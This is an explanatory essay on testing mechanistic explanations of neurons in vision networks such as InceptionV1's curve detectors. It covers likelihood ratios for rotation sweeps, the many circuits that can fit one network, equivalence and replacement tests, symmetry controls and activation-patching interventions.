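Suppose a researcher thinks a unit detects curves, and the rival explanation is that it detects straight edges with the bright side on top. Both explanations predict one peak per full turn for a filled shape. Say, for illustration, that a real curve detector passes an orientation sweep 95% of the time and the edge detector 60% of the time. A pass multiplies the odds in favor of the curve detector by 0.95/0.60, or about 1.6. If the two explanations were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the unit detects curves rises only from 50% to 61%.

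A joint sweep of orientation and curvature is much harder for an edge detector to pass, because it should respond most strongly to the straightest shapes. If an edge detector passes only 5% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds of the explanation being tested by 19, raising its probability from 50% to 95%. All these percentages are invented, but they show why the choice of stimuli can matter more than the closeness of the match.

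In this example, the orientation sweep is better at refuting than at confirming. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.40, or one eighth. Repeating the sweep on similar shapes adds little evidence. Ten independent passes would multiply the odds by almost 100, but these passes are not independent, because an edge detector that passes on one shape will probably pass on the others for the same reason.

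He and colleagues turn this idea into a general limit. They define an information distance D, the average evidence per trial that separates the true mechanism from the nearest one that would make the claim false. A test that is sure to establish a true claim, and that accepts a false one with probability at most α, needs at least

log(1/α) / D

trials on average. If D is zero, no amount of data is enough. They built an example from two small networks, one with feedback loops and one without, that produce the same outputs with the same probabilities after a fixed delay. Comparing inputs with those outputs gives no evidence about which network is which. Recording one unit inside is expected to give odds of 20 to 1 after about 17 trials, and recording all four units after about four.

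A sweep already records internal units, but the same problem recurs when explaining one of those units. If a researcher asks how a curve detector in mixed3b works, the detector's tuning curve is the output and the units of mixed3a are the interior. The network computes the mixed3a responses anyway, so the researcher can record them during the same sweep with almost no extra computation.

Rival mechanisms occur in practice. In a study by He and colleagues, 30 small networks learned to track whether the number of ones in a sequence was odd or even, and all 30 were always right. Ten of them needed only two hidden units to carry the answer, nineteen needed three, and one needed four. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) gives the example of addition in which numbers wrap around, as hours do. Small changes in training produce two different algorithms for this task, known as Clock and Pizza.

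### Explanations that fit equally well

The likelihood calculation compares only mechanisms that someone has thought of. To see how many others there might be, Méloux, Portet and colleagues studied networks small enough for them to list every candidate (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025). One network had two hidden layers of three units each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. They found 85 parts in it that each computed XOR perfectly when run alone. On average, each part's units could be read as logic gates in about 536 consistent ways.

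They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for it in the network. This method changes an internal value in both the algorithm and the network, then checks that the outputs change in the same way. They tested only two candidate algorithms but found 159 perfect matches, including some for each. Larger networks allowed more explanations. The median number of gate readings grew from 38 to 910,000 when the width of the hidden layers rose from two to five.

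These counts are unlikely to carry over directly to tuning curves. XOR has only four possible inputs, and reading a unit as true or false ignores most of its activity, while an explanation of a tuning curve has to match the curve's height at every angle. The number of explanations also fell when a network had to learn up to four functions at once, and InceptionV1 has to distinguish 1,000 categories. But a larger network that Méloux and colleagues trained to tell handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Preferring the simplest explanation did not single one out in their experiments.

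*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats an explanation as a surrogate used to answer questions about the network, and scores it by its average error over a chosen set of questions. If at least one explanation answers every question correctly, removing questions keeps every such explanation and may admit others. A rotation sweep covers only a narrow set of questions, of the form "How does this unit respond to this curve at angle θ?", so many explanations may answer all of them correctly.

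Whether this matters depends on what the surrogate is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that someone who wants only prediction or control can accept several incompatible explanations. But anyone claiming that a surrogate works the same way as the network needs evidence against the alternatives.

### Checking the steps as well as the result

Palumbo and colleagues propose requirements that go beyond matching outputs. They divide both the network and its explanation into steps, with rules for translating activations into the explanation's terms and back. Four of their requirements can be tested by counting errors:

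- **Prefix equivalence:** the explanation, run from the start, predicts the network's state after each step.
- **Component equivalence:** each step of the explanation predicts the next state when given the network's true previous state.
- **Prefix replaceability:** replacing the network's first steps with the explanation's leaves the final output the same.
- **Component replaceability:** so does replacing any single step.

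For the curve circuit, prefix equivalence means predicting the early responses to a curve and then the later ones from that prediction. Component equivalence means checking only the subtraction, using the measured early responses. Both tests are necessary because small errors can build up. If each of ten steps is wrong 2% of the time, the whole explanation could be wrong up to 20% of the time.

One of their results shows that comparing outputs alone can favor the less accurate account of a network's internals. They trained a small transformer to decide whether a logical formula has a solution, and compared two accounts of 34 of its hidden units. In the simpler account, a unit becomes active if any of a certain set of solutions works. In the more detailed one, some solutions can also suppress the unit. The error in predicting the hidden units' state was at most 31% for the simpler account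 and at most 18% for the detailed one. But when each account replaced the network's own steps, the simpler one changed the output less often, at most 0.3% of the time compared with 1.3%.

These error rates also let us rank imperfect explanations. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) criticizes causal abstraction, a related standard that requires matching the effects of interventions, for being pass-or-fail. An explanation of the curve detectors that fails only for fur should rank above one that fails at half of all angles.

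Tuning curves take continuous values, so the researcher has to decide how close two values must be to count as equal, and that choice can determine the result. When Palumbo and colleagues tested an explanation of modular addition, one middle step matched perfectly when they ignored differences that had no later effect, but failed every time when they rounded values to one decimal place.

### Symmetry that any mechanism would show

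Some sweeps would succeed under almost any mechanism, such as those that test for the shifts convolution guarantees or for the flat tuning curves of a dictionary trained for invariance. The right explanation and its rivals pass these sweeps equally often, so the ratio of their pass rates is 1 and a pass is not evidence for the explanation.

Comparing the trained network with an untrained one, the control described earlier, reveals symmetry that comes from the design. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* says 20 copies with random weights are enough for a simple test. If the trained network scores higher than all 20, the chance of that happening by luck is at most 1 in 21.

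A random copy of the network can't reveal symmetry that comes from the training images. If training included a mirrored version of every photograph, the trained network will tend to treat left and right alike, whichever mechanism it uses to recognize objects. The random copy would lack this symmetry, so the trained network would seem to pass the test because of its mechanism. A better control is a second network trained without the mirrored photographs. If its responses are still symmetric, the mirrored photographs were not needed to produce the symmetry.

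Symmetry in the responses remains a useful finding even when its origin is plain. It just can't decide between mechanisms that all share it.

### When the prediction fails

A prediction can fail even when the explanation is right. The software may have damaged the image, the drawing may be too unlike a photograph, or the network may be erratic.

| Possible cause | Typical sign | Check |
|---|---|---|
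| Image processing | the error is smallest at quarter turns | redraw the shape at each angle instead of rotating it |
| Unnatural stimulus | drawings fail but photographs pass | turn a drawing into a photograph in small steps |
| Fragile network | large jumps between nearly identical images | average over small changes in position and radius |
| Wrong explanation | the error survives these checks | compare predicted and measured responses layer by layer |

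Ruling out other causes of failure, such as blurred images, restores much of a failed sweep's value as evidence. In the example above, a failed orientation sweep cut the odds by a factor of eight because a real curve detector failed only 5% of the time, while the rival failed 40% of the time. If blurred images make the real detector fail 30% of the time and the rival still fails 40%, the same failure multiplies the odds by 0.75, which makes it weak evidence.

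Unlike the other innocent causes, fragility is a property of the network. The wisps in the curve detectors' heatmaps are an example. An explanation that predicts only the smooth part of the response may be right about what the unit detects but leave out part of how it computes the answer. Averaging the wisps away is reasonable when testing a claim about what the unit detects, but not when testing a claim about how it computes the answer.

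A faithful surrogate should therefore reproduce the original's irregularities as well as its smooth curve. Suppose the smooth prediction at 0, 18, 36 and 54 degrees is (10, 7, 2, 0), and the original gives (10, 5, 3, 0). A surrogate that matches the smooth prediction has a correlation of 0.96 with the original but reproduces none of the irregularity. Subtracting the smooth curve from the original leaves a remainder of (0, −2, 1, 0). A second surrogate that gives (10, 5.5, 2.5, 0) leaves (0, −1.5, 0.5, 0), which has nearly the same pattern. Four points are far too few for a comparison, but a match between remainders over hundreds of images would be strong evidence for the surrogate, because a rival mechanism would be unlikely to deviate from the curve in the same places.

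However, shared irregularities can have a trivial cause. If the software blurs an image when rotating it by 45 degrees, the original and the surrogate may both respond less at that angle. The remainders should therefore come from shapes redrawn at each angle.

A simple surrogate may also be right to omit some irregularities, because they may be interference between features, which Olah would not want it to copy. Researchers can fairly leave interference out if they say so and if the surrogate's errors look like interference when tested. Errors caused by interference should grow when other features are present in the image.

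### Designing a stronger sweep

Joint sweeps, which vary several properties together, partly address the problem of coverage. A sweep over twenty angles, ten radii and six hues produces 1,200 images and tests three directions of change at each. Small random changes to the pixels, like the random lists in Jacobian matching, also test directions that don't correspond to any named property.

When the rival explanation is known, it is better to choose the images on which the two explanations disagree most. Both predictions are available before the network runs, so a program can search thousands of possible drawings for the largest difference. As He and colleagues prove, a researcher doesn't need to know the best mix of tests in advance. When the permitted error is very small, a procedure that keeps updating its estimate of the mechanism and uses it to choose the next tests needs about as few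 trials as the best fixed plan.

Predicting where a unit or family will fail helps distinguish mechanisms that share the same symmetry. In any family of rotated detectors, the peak response moves from unit to unit as the input rotates. Only an explanation based on InceptionV1's own weights can predict the angles at which the ten curve detectors leave a gap, or which unit will have a second bump and how high it will be.

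A fitted surrogate should be tested on transformations that were not used to fit it. If a transcoder was fitted to photographs and rotated curves, for example, the test could bend the curve or change the hue on only one side of it.

To find inputs that the claimed circuit leaves out, a researcher needs to test natural contexts, for example by placing the same drawn curve on fur, grass and brick and repeating the orientation sweep on each background. The claimed circuit predicts how much each background should change the response through its early units, so a large unexplained change points to a missing input. Random patches without curves are still necessary, because some inputs may be unrelated to any background the researcher would think to try.

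Changing the network's weights tests a mechanism more directly. In the earlier example with an echo of 3, deleting the negative weights from opposite curves should bring back a later response of about 3. Deleting the corresponding weights in a surrogate should produce the same change. If the echo still doesn't appear in the original network, something else must have been suppressing it.

Interventions on activations can also mislead. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 units in a small language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random units had almost no effect. The result held on new questions. But replacing the 12 units' values with their values from other questions changed almost nothing, because they were nearly constant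 across questions. The model depended on these units, but there was no evidence that they carried information about a particular city. Likewise, setting an early curve unit to zero doesn't show that it carries orientation. Replacing its value with one recorded at another angle is a better test.

In the four-unit circuit, the researcher can show a curve at 0 degrees but overwrite the four early responses with those for a curve at 90 degrees, changing (10, 4, 0, 4) to (4, 10, 4, 0). If these units are enough to determine orientation, the later responses should change from (10, 0, 0, 0) to (0, 10, 0, 0), even though the image has not changed. This result would not show that only these units can determine orientation. In another of Yavuz's experiments, separate parts of a 12-unit group could often change the answer on their own.

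The reverse replacement tests whether other units contribute. The researcher keeps the four early curve responses and overwrites every other unit in that layer with its value from a different image. If only those four contribute, the later responses should stay at (10, 0, 0, 0). If the other values come from a photograph of fur, the unit with the hidden input will rise from 10 to 18, even though the input image is still a plain drawn curve.
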